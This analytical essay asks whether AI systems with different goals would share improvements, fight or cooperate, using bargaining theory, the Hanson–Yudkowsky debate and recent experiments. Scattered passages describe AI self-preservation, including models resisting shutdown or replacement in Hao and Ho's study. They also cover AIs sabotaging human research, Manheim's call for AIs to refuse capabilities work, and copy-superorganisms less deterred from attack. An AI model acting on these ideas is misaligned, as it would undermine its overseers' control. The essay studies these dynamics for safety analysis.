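B therefore gains from A's research when more than half of it leaks, and loses when less than half does. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores this effect on the other firm. When leaks are large, both firms do too little research and would do more if they set their budgets together. When leaks are small, each firm does research partly to take business from the other, so they would do less if they set their budgets together.

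The two firms in the model still compete for customers, and neither cares whether the other prospers. They need only an agreement about research that each can enforce. A large population of AI systems that exchanged improvements freely might need something similar, because free exchange could otherwise slow the discovery of new improvements.

### How AI companies treat their rivals

AI companies already decide what to sell to rivals, what to give away and what to guard. They have sold each other a lot. In October 2025, Google and Anthropic announced a deal that would give Anthropic access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI also rented computing power from Google that year. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added Claude to its office software.

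The companies were much more protective of anything that might help a rival build a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their strongest models secret, and both barred customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing ones. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

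AI companies also gave some things away. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, which OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems that summer and published the results. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model, and the model's license allowed anyone to train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, but not those of its best models.

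The companies seem to have decided what to share based more on how much it would help a competitor than on whose goals they agreed with. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity, but each guarded its methods from the other. They may not share a goal in the sense used here, since each may want to build it first. A customer that rents chips doesn't learn how to make them, and a technical standard is more useful when everyone adopts it. DeepSeek probably gave up less by publishing than the leaders would have, because a secret method is worth less when rivals already have better ones, and openness attracts users.

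AI systems with different long-run goals might share less than these companies do. The companies mostly want revenue, which they can earn by selling to each other. They also hire each other's engineers, who bring knowledge, and the American ones can sue each other in the same courts. Still, their behavior shows that rivals may trade heavily in goods and services but refuse to share the improvements that would make a collective takeoff possible.

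In the first post of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool, which used its tools to make better tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted this could work, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team, which invented the mouse, had come closest to the plan, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. If Hanson was right, an AI system that hides its improvements gives up access to most of the improvements it needs.

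But a secret that let A dominate most industries would be worth far more than 10. Suppose it were worth 1,000 to A if kept and still only 6 if shared. One idea from B in return could not make up the difference. Even in a continuing exchange, A would gain from sharing only if it were more than 99.4 percent sure at every step that another idea would follow. The value of such a lead depends on how long it would last and how much its owner cares about what happens afterward.

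## Do goals that reach far into the future make sharing harder?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, far-sighted systems cooperate more easily, because each one keeps sharing as long as it cares enough about later rounds. But in that game, both systems start every round as strong as before. If a system can gain a lead today that lasts or grows, caring more about the future gives it more reason to pursue that lead.

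AI systems may be much more patient than people. Hanson suggested one reason in *Evolved Desires* (2008). A generation from now, a parent will be too old to reproduce and can only help its children, who each carry half its genes. Evolution should therefore lead it to value resources a generation from now half as much as resources today. With 30-year generations, that is a discount factor of about 0.98 a year. Creatures that reproduce by copying themselves don't have this reason to discount the future, and neither would software.

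### When sharing changes who is stronger

Suppose A and B divide an output worth 1 in every period. Either can start a fight, which permanently destroys 20 percent of the output and gives the winner the rest. A would win a fight today with probability 0.6. But B is about to get A's best discovery, and from tomorrow B would win with probability 0.8.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in every period. If it keeps the peace, the most B can offer it today is the whole output, worth 1. From tomorrow, B could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves A at most 0.36. With a discount factor of δ, A prefers to fight if

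0.48/(1 − δ) > 1 + 0.36δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > 0.8125. The table gives A's average result per period, with later periods discounted.

| A's discount factor | Fighting now | The best possible peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

An impatient A takes today's output and lets B have the future, but a patient A fights. Both would do better by splitting output evenly forever, which would give each 0.5, while a fight today gives A an expected 0.48 and B 0.32. B can't credibly promise such a split, which is the commitment problem that Goldstein described between humans and increasingly powerful AIs.

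If A can instead keep the discovery secret, the odds stay the same and neither side has to fight. This commitment problem may therefore usually lead to peace without sharing. A has reason to attack only if the discovery is going to leak or B is about to make it independently.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used the same reasoning to explain why a declining state might start a war. It attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects its rival to attack. In his account, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and both want to avoid the losses from fighting. So A and B could know each other's goals perfectly and still have this problem.

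Fearon's example of the Winter War of 1939 resembles the sharing of a discovery, because the concession itself would have changed the balance of power. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more. Stalin had no way to commit himself not to do this, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had wanted to avoid.

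Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition under which very patient rivals are sure to fight. It holds when the change in the odds of winning, multiplied by the fraction of output that survives a war, is greater than the fraction that war destroys. Here the odds move by 40 percentage points and war destroys 20 percent of output, so the condition is met, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. At that level of destruction, a shift of less than 25 points wouldn't meet it. Selling an hour of computing time or a translation changes the balance by far less than that, so the problem mostly concerns major improvements.

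### How much sharing would have to achieve

The example leaves out the main reason to share, which is that sharing may increase total output. Suppose A can keep its discovery secret, and the two always divide the output according to their odds of winning a fight. If A doesn't share, it gets 0.6 in every period. If it shares, it gets all of today's output in exchange, and from tomorrow on it gets a fifth of whatever the two can produce with the discovery.

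| A's discount factor | Output must grow to at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (no growth needed) |
| 0.8 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.8 times |
| 0.99 | 3.0 times |

If A is very patient, it shares a discovery only if sharing roughly triples output, because its portion of that output falls from three-fifths to one-fifth and a single payment hardly matters over a long future. A would therefore keep secret a discovery that doubled output forever, even though sharing it would be a huge gain for the two together.

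### When winning once is enough

Fearon compared two rivals, each able to destroy the other, to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings don't help them keep the peace, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

A lead can make sharing harder even if it wouldn't destroy the rival. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argued that war can bring "compounding rewards" when doing better than a rival today means doing better tomorrow. A peaceful settlement divides what is available now, but each side gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) presented a model in which rivals waste more on conflict when they value the future more and when resources can grow faster. Forecasts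 of a collective takeoff predict rapid growth, so the prospect of a takeoff might itself make rivals less willing to cooperate.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested the idea in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, using 72 participants at a university laboratory. Pairs competed for 100 points a round, and each participant spent 30 points a round to defend their claim. If both chose to split the points, each made 20 in every round. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked a winner, who made 40 in the first round while the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner took all 100 points without spending anything on defense, and the loser got nothing.

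| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, participants chose to fight much more often when there was a good chance of later rounds. In Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used the same three probabilities but offered nobody a lasting advantage, a longer future made participants cooperate more. However, McBride and Skaperdas let participants choose only once per match, so their experiment didn't test whether rivals who kept meeting could have learned to stop paying for defense.

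That payment explains much of the result. In the experiment, the pair gave up 60 points in every round of peace, while a fight destroyed 30 points once and ended the need for defense. Similarly, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one of two very patient rivals prefers war if it destroys a smaller fraction of output than they spend on deterring each other. Patience can also raise that spending. In a version of McBride and Skaperdas's model where the rivals choose how much to spend, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubled spending in a case where a fight destroys half of one period's output.

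### When only the final share counts

Some far-reaching goals make sharing difficult even if nobody ever fights. Suppose system A wants only to own as much as possible once AI systems have claimed everything they can reach. That total is finite, so A's success depends on its share. Pooling discoveries might let every system expand sooner, but starting earlier adds very little to the total.

Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe humanity could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. On that estimate, starting to expand into space a thousand years earlier would increase A's final holdings by one part in five million. If the deal that made this possible also cut A's share from 50 percent to 49.9, A would lose 10,000 times as much as it gained. A could therefore refuse the deal without disliking B, simply because both want the same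 finite stock of resources.

Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. In the late 1980s, Joseph Grieco argued that states often turn down deals that would benefit both sides because they fear that the other side will gain more. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as the number of states grows. For example, suppose several AI systems are the same size, and a deal between two of them, A and B, would make A 5 percent larger and B 10 percent larger.

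| Number of systems | A's share without the deal | A's share with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% |

With only two systems, the deal reduces A's share. With ten, A falls slightly behind B but gains on the other eight, so it should accept even if it cares only about its share. A also has to consider that B might make the deal with another system instead. Sharing would therefore be much harder for two very large AI systems than for many smaller ones.

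Powell argued in another article, also from 1991, that states may worry about relative gains without having any such goal. In his model, each state cares only about how much it gets itself. The states fail to cooperate when fighting would do them little harm, because a partner that gains more could use its strength to attack. They can cooperate when fighting would do them great harm. If A's concern comes from fear of attack, better defenses would remove it. They wouldn't help if A's goal is the final share itself, since B can outgrow A without attacking.

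A goal can reach far into the future without having this form. A system that wanted to keep one forest alive for a billion years would need security, but it would have little use for most of the universe.

### Would a far-sighted system gamble?

So far A has treated a 60 percent chance of winning 0.8 as equal to a certain 0.48. Hanson disagreed with Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, about whether far-sighted agents would be this indifferent to risk. Hanson quoted Shulman's view in *Evolved Desires*, and the argument continued in the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted.

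Shulman considered lineages, groups of related agents that compete to fill the solar system and the space beyond it. He argued that evolution would favor agents who value outcomes almost in proportion to the share of resources their lineage ends up with. To such an agent, a 1 percent chance of taking everything is about as good as a guaranteed 1 percent from a peaceful division among 100 lineages. It would therefore prefer a war in which the winner destroyed every other lineage if its chance of winning were slightly above 1 percent.

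Hanson thought that selection favors logarithmic preferences, under which each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. To compare the two views on Shulman's gamble, suppose the losers keep a millionth of the resources. (A logarithmic agent would never accept any risk of ending up with exactly nothing.)

| How the agent values its share | 1 percent for certain | 1 percent chance of everything |
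|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| By its logarithm (base 10) | −2 | −5.94 |

Shulman's agent is indifferent between the certain share and the gamble. Hanson's agent much prefers the certain share, and would choose even a certain share of slightly more than a millionth over the gamble.

Hanson's reason was that long-run success is the product of many rounds of growth. A commenter on the original post, whom Hanson addressed as Wei, gave an example. In each round, every member of a lineage can have 100 offspring for certain or take an even chance of having 1 or 1,000, and everyone who takes the risk in a given round gets the same result. After ten rounds, a cautious lineage has grown by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, while a risk-taking lineage with five good rounds and five bad ones has grown by only 10<sup>15</sup>. The risk-taking lineage comes out ahead only if at least seven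 of the ten rounds go well, which happens about 17 percent of the time. Its chance of being ahead shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue, so after a long time the most numerous lineage will almost certainly be a cautious one.

But Hanson had also claimed that even agents who cared only about their final total would come to act cautiously. Wei showed that this is wrong if they value the total in proportion to its size. The risky choice produces about 500 offspring on average, compared with 100 for the cautious one, so an agent that wants the highest expected total takes the risk every time. It will almost certainly end up with less than a cautious agent would, but the tiny chance of an enormous total makes its expected total higher.

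Yudkowsky raised several objections to Hanson's argument:

- He first doubted that preferences could be logarithmic over both short and long periods. Hanson explained why they could, and Yudkowsky accepted this.
- He then argued that agents who care about the total would act just as cautiously from round to round, so selection would have no difference in behavior to work on. Wei's example counts against this objection, because the two kinds of agent make different choices.
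- He pointed out that growth doesn't always multiply. A small lineage might pay "an intergalactic Warren Buffett" a tenth of its resources to recreate copies of it in a billion years. If such contracts were possible, agents who simply wanted high numbers might use them and become the majority.
- He expected AIs that can modify themselves to become maximizers of expected utility, and thought that many of them would probably value resources in proportion to the total. He added that agents content with "enough" would be less dangerous, since they would take over only if they were sure of winning or felt strongly threatened.

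Shulman added that agents with foresight could pursue total success directly and adapt to new circumstances without waiting for evolution. Hanson answered that an agent would have to be quite confident that a war was the last of its kind before treating it as a simple bet, since a lineage that won the solar system could still die out in any of the struggles of the next trillion years.

Hanson was probably right about what survives many rounds of shared risk, but we can infer little from this about the first powerful AI systems, because their attitudes to risk will come from how developers train them. Assadi also notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if technology keeps changing quickly, selection has little time to favor the practices that suit any one level of it.

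The dispute matters because cautious agents have much less reason to fight. If A and B in the first example had logarithmic preferences and the loser of a fight again kept a millionth, B would accept about 5 percent of the output rather than fight, even with an 80 percent chance of winning. Many peaceful splits would therefore be acceptable to B and better for A than war, at any level of patience. A might still keep its discovery secret, because a stronger B could use A's fear of losing to push it into accepting very little.

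### Making it safe to share

Compensating A for the discovery may not prevent a fight. In the first example, B already gives A everything it has today, and a patient A still prefers to fight. Any further compensation would have to come from B's future income, which B can't credibly promise. B could instead hand over some of its strength, such as computer chips or power plants. Fearon notes that European states sometimes did this in the era of balance-of-power politics, when a state that gained territory might let its rivals gain some too. If B gave up enough to reduce its chance of winning tomorrow from 0.8 to 0.6, A could get as much as 0.52 per period in peace and would no longer have to fight to avoid a worse future.

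A could also release the discovery in parts. Powell describes Fearon's result that rivals can avoid war while one gradually gives up territory to the other, as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly. In A's case, two installments could move the odds by 20 points each. A would release the second only if B had compensated it for the first and offered enough for the rest. This works only if A can withhold the second part. If B can work it out from the first, A has in effect given away everything at once. And if B is going to reach 80 percent in two steps regardless, A still prefers to fight at the start if its discount factor is 0.95, because it expects 0.48 from fighting and at most 0.42 from waiting.

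Hanson liked a remedy from the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who profit from the First World War. A player whose country is threatened may buy control of the country threatening it. He thought conflicting groups in a modern economy could likewise reduce conflict by buying shares in each other. If A owned 19 percent of B, it could get its own 0.36 plus 19 percent of B's 0.64, which is slightly more than the 0.48 it expects from a fight. But B might cancel A's shares once it was stronger, so joint ownership needs a court to enforce it, or code that neither side can change. Merging their goals would go further, because there would no longer be a separate B that could break the deal.

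Some prizes, such as control over a single powerful system, are hard to divide. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists shared control and side payments among the possible solutions. Powell points out that the rivals could also draw lots, which would give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. The problem is again commitment, because a loser that could still fight would have a reason to ignore the draw.

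All of these arrangements depend on A verifying what B will be able to do later. Information about the present isn't enough, because A already knows everything about B in the first example. For instance, B might agree to use the discovery only on computers that both of them monitor, which could keep its chance of winning at 0.6.

Inspections can also reveal what a system has most reason to hide. Fearon gives the example of Japan, which had a better chance against Russia in 1904 than the Russians believed. Proving this might have won Japan concessions without a war, but revealing how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, warns that secrecy and commitment problems could both lead to an attack before one side builds it.

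## How much do shared goals help, and would they last?

If A and B had the same long-run goals, A would have no reason to hide a discovery from B or to attack before B grew stronger, because B would use its strength for the same ends. Rivals can trade without shared goals, but groups that share goals might still grow faster.

### What shared goals save

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people form companies, even when markets work well, because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. Inside a firm, a manager can just tell an employee what to do. But managing gets harder as a firm grows, so a firm expands only until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it.

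AI systems with shared goals could save more than a firm does, because a firm still has to watch its employees. They would check each other's work for mistakes but not for cheating. They also wouldn't need to haggle over prices or guard their secrets and power supplies from each other. The cost of defense in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment suggests that going without such guarding can save a lot.

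Small savings on these precautions also compound. Suppose two groups start at the same size. One has shared goals, spends nothing on precautions, and grows 20 percent a year. The other has mixed goals, loses a tenth of that growth to precautions, and grows 18 percent. After 40 years, the first group is nearly twice as large as the second. Competition could therefore make shared goals common even if a collective takeoff doesn't require them.

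### Copies that accept being replaced

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition among emulations, which are software copies of human brains, would favor superorganisms. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

For example, a superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. A superorganism could also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers, and delete the rest.

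Improved AI workers would be easy to pirate, because anyone who obtained one could copy it. If the copies multiplied freely, wages would fall to the cost of running them, and whoever had paid for the research would earn little. Shulman pointed out that members of a superorganism could limit their own copying, so the group would profit from its discovery without needing a court to prevent piracy.

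Loyalty within a group can make the group more dangerous to others. Shulman imagined two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, so the threat of retaliation would deter it much less.

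Current language models don't automatically accept being replaced by a copy, but developers can easily train them to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to, making a separate version of each model for each answer. The exchanges contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to another system.

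| What the model learned to identify with | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

These were answers to imaginary scenarios, and a model might act differently if someone were really about to shut it down.

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from shared goals. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computing. A superorganism would need property law anyway, to stop other groups' copies from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying the same law among its own members would cost little extra. Hanson also noted that both evolution and human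 organizations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. He expected workers trained for the same job to be copies of one emulation, which would help them coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason for this to spread to a whole civilization.

Hanson's reply is convincing for goods and services, which courts can handle, but weaker for secret improvements, which are hard to protect in court. Groups with shared goals would therefore have their greatest advantage in pooling self-improvements. A discovery could pass freely to every member that could use it.

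### The costs of sameness

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* systems estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has an average squared error of 1. If the correlation between any two systems' errors is *r*, the average of their estimates has a squared error of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies have a squared error of 0.5005, slightly worse than the 0.5 of two independent systems.

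The same problem affects goals. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) warn in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a single aligned system is a single point of failure. If its goals are subtly wrong, no competitor or independent check can limit the damage.

A group of copies also has less variety. Hanson argued that innovation would suffer if one central emulation allowed only brief copies of itself. Copies that worked longer at different jobs would learn different things, which might be hard to combine in one mind. The emulation that was best on average might be worse at every job than a specialist. Unless the group traded with outsiders, it would also miss the gains that come from wanting different things, as in the trade of water for copper.

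Two systems with different designs could share a long-run goal and make different mistakes, which would avoid much of this problem. But copying a system is the easiest way to be fairly sure that two systems have the same goal, and it is also the way most likely to give them the same errors.

### Why shared goals are not enough

Suppose A and B have the same goal, and each must choose one of two standards for exchanging skills. The numbers measure how good each result is for both of them.

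| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 10 | 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0 | 6 |

A and B both want to end up with X. But if A thinks there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that B will choose Y, A does better by choosing Y too. They can then settle on Y, the worse standard, and neither can do better by switching alone.

A single message would solve this problem, but messages can be slow or expensive. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this in their theory of teams, whose members share a goal but know different things. Suppose A and B share a power line that can support only one at a time. Each hour, each has an even chance of receiving an urgent job, and knows only about its own. Finishing a job is worth 10 to both. If both start a job, the line fails and neither finishes.

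Without communicating, A and B can expect at most 5 an hour, either by letting only A use the line or by each using it whenever it has a job. If they tell each other about their jobs, they can finish one whenever either has one. This happens three-quarters of the time, so they can expect 7.5 an hour. They should therefore communicate only if it costs less than 2.5 an hour.

Shared goals make the messages trustworthy. If A cared only about its own jobs, it might claim to have a job every hour to keep B off the line. Hanson is right that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, but matched values remove the incentive to lie, which is one of the main obstacles to coordination.

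### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, studied AI agents that act for different people. Their measures separate what the agents want from what they can do:

- **Individual alignment:** how closely an agent's preferences match those of the person it acts for.
- **Individual capability:** how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
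- **Collective alignment:** how closely the agents' preferences match each other.
- **Collective capability:** how far the agents can improve on the worst result that selfish play would produce.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these four can vary while the other three stay the same. Agents can therefore be good or bad at working together whether their preferences are nearly identical or quite different.

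In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the autobahn, congestion reduces its value to 3 each. If both take the beach road, each gets 0. A selfish car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took turns, with one car on each road, each would average 4. A car gets 6 only when the other takes the beach road, so their conflicting preferences limit them to an average of 4 each. They get 3 instead of 4 because they don't cooperate.

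If both cars were trying only to maximize the total, they would aim to take different roads. But they would still have to decide which car went where, and if each chose the beach road to defer to the other, they would get nothing.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that even when agents are individually perfect and have almost identical preferences, the only equilibrium can be nearly as bad as possible. The traveler's dilemma, a game the economist Kaushik Basu described in 1994, shows how. A and B each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each gets that amount. Otherwise, whoever named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

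A and B want nearly the same thing in this game, because both do much better when the numbers are high. But if B says 100, A gets 101 by saying 99. B would then do better by saying 98, and this reasoning continues until both say 2. People usually choose numbers much higher than 2 when the bonus is small, so careful reasoners with nearly shared goals might do worse than ordinary people.

When preferences match exactly, some outcome is best for everyone, but the agents may still settle on another one, as in the game with two standards. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games, slight errors could also leave agents close to the worst possible result, even though perfectly rational agents would get the best.

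Sourbut and colleagues simulated small random games and found that the people did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate when a game has only about ten outcomes. The relative importance of the two could be quite different in an economy with millions of agents.

Trivedi and colleagues make a related argument about systems that developers train as if the rest of the world would not react to them. They imagine three competing AI reservation services that learn to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done what its designers asked.

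This example shows that serving one's own user well isn't enough, but it doesn't show that shared goals would fail, because the services are loyal to different users. If every service cared equally about all diners, none would have a reason to make phantom bookings. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that a society can have several stable patterns of behavior, some much worse than others, and that habits and shared infrastructure can make a bad one hard to leave. This problem can remain even when everyone wants the same thing.

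They argue that even a more capable system could not simply predict how everyone else will respond, because others may change their behavior when they know the system is predicting it, and because the spread of a new system creates situations that no past data describe. Prediction is especially hard when the systems are improving, since what system A learned about system B's behavior last year may be of little use once B has changed.

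### Would a system build its own successor?

So far we have assumed that the systems keep their goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that they can't count on this. An AI's more capable successor could have goals that conflict with its own, just as people worry that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with theirs. The AI therefore has reason not to build a successor until it can be sure of the successor's goals.

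Copying an AI system's goal into its successor may not be enough to align the two. Suppose system A's goal is to maximize the number of paper clips that A itself makes. A successor given the same goal will try to maximize the number that it makes itself, so the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks goals of this kind will be common, because developers usually reward a system for what it does rather than for what happens in the world, whoever causes it.

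Using the same training process may not give systems the same goal either, because a system can learn a goal that only resembles the one its training rewarded. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, a system trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor finds that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but by the first system's values it would waste metal that could have been bent.

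Salib expects AIs to become able first to recognize this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to control a successor's goals. His evidence is that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

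The strength of this reason depends on what a system has to lose. Suppose system A expects a payoff of 10 if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that keeps its goals, and 0 if it builds one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance that its goals survive is above 10 percent. If A expected 60 by staying as it is, that chance would have to be above 60 percent. If a rival was about to overtake A and leave it with only 1, any chance above 1 percent would be enough.

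### Objections to Salib's argument

One objection rests on this last case, since AIs may face the same kind of race that people do. If 99 systems refuse to build successors and one doesn't care about keeping its goals, that one may overtake the rest. Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people do, for example by reading each other's code, and that only a few systems may be able to improve themselves at first. He also suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to stop people from building a more capable rival.

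In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim urges AI systems to refuse such work, partly because a company will discard each model once it has a better one. But Manheim also notes that companies can keep trying until a model complies, or punish models that refuse. A commenter on the post described a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs declined to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. People presumably played the AIs, so the exercise is better evidence of what persuades people than of what will persuade AIs.

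A second problem for Salib's argument is that many improvements don't threaten a system's goals. A system could run on faster chips, use better tools, or get help from narrow programs with no long-run goals. Salib argues that a very large increase in speed might still change what a system values, and that building chip factories would be hard to hide from people. But Weng and colleagues' agents improved considerably without changing their language model. A system could make many such gains before it had to risk changing its goals.

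Those gains might also help it design a safer successor. An AI can run tests on copies of itself, and may have access to the training process that produced it. Salib doubts that this access helps much, since nobody can yet read a large network's goals from its weights. Even if he is right, simple goals may be easier for a system to check and pass on than complicated ones. A system with simple goals might then resume improving itself sooner, and people wouldn't necessarily want that system to be ahead.

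Some systems may have little to lose from a change of goals. A commenter in *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom* pointed out that an AI whose goal is for capabilities to increase mainly needs to avoid destroying the conditions for further progress. Its successor's other aims would matter little to it.

A system's choice could also depend on what it counts as its own survival. In Hao and Ho's study, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a change of weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Models trained to identify with a goal became more willing to accept most changes other than a change of goal. When given control over a successor, several of the trained models also tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. So training might lead a system to welcome a successor, or to try to pass on its goals secretly.

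### Have goals lasted so far?

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six language models repeatedly revised themselves. A core of shared values persisted across models and rounds, and no model developed values that favored deception or harm. But the experiments tested the models' stated values, not their behavior. For more than 100 rounds, a blind judge couldn't tell each new version of GPT-4o from the one before it, so its values may have lasted because little else changed.

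Competition could also cause AI systems to lose their goals over time. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents different values and held them fixed while the agents improved. Agents with values that favored openness to change did better on new data, and agents with conservative values did worse than agents with no assigned values. When the agents could revise their own values, their performance differed less. These values are closer to styles of work than to long-run goals. Still, if some goals make a system improve more slowly, a group that holds them must choose between changing them and falling behind. Shulman feared that competition could force emulations to adopt productive changes, even ones that might alter their values.

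His superorganisms would prevent drift by deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from a saved version whose loyalty they had tested. But deleting a copy also erases what it learned. To improve, the group has to adopt a new saved version and check that version's goals too.

### Agreements between parties that may change

Even a small risk of losing a goal at each redesign becomes large over many redesigns. If each new version of A has a 99 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals have a 37 percent chance of lasting through 100 versions. If B has the same risk independently, the chance that both keep their goals is 13 percent. A merged goal could also be lost each time the merged system redesigns itself.

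An agreement that relies on shared goals may be less durable than one between rivals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a successor with different goals would still have reason to cooperate if it was patient enough and couldn't gain a lasting advantage by cheating. But systems that relied on their shared goals, and so never set up courts or defenses, would have neither to protect them if those goals diverged.

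Suppose A could protect itself completely against B for 10 a year, and B could take 2,000 from A if B's goals changed. A should go without protection only if the chance of such a change is below 0.5 percent a year. Systems that improve quickly may therefore have to keep paying for some of the monitoring and protection that shared goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

Salib's argument also applies to improvements a system gets from others. If system A offers system B a new training method, B has to consider whether using it would change B's goals, even if A is honest and the method works. A skill file or a separate tool is less risky, because B can stop using it. So systems that want to preserve their goals might share instructions and tools freely but be cautious about anything that changes their weights.

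Rivals could also agree to limit how they improve themselves, for example by making only changes they can show are unlikely to alter their goals. They would then have to inspect each other without giving away their secrets. Shulman suggested joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each group, that could send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would erase any secrets they had seen and keep their loyalties from drifting. But resetting would also keep the inspectors from improving along with the systems they inspect, so the groups would eventually have to replace them with more capable inspectors and check the goals of those too.

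## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

AI agents have begun to trade, bargain and fix prices with each other in experiments. They usually have separate tasks and accounts, but nobody has shown that they have long-run goals. The experiments can therefore test whether separate interests stop agents from dealing with each other, but they are weaker evidence about agents whose goals differ deeply.

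### Trade without instructions to trade

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start to trade without being told to. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six copies of a GPT or DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount whenever it used its model. An agent that ran out of energy was permanently eliminated. Agents could gain energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, vote for a leader and give each other energy. Their instructions included a sentence about surviving but didn't prescribe how to deal with other agents.

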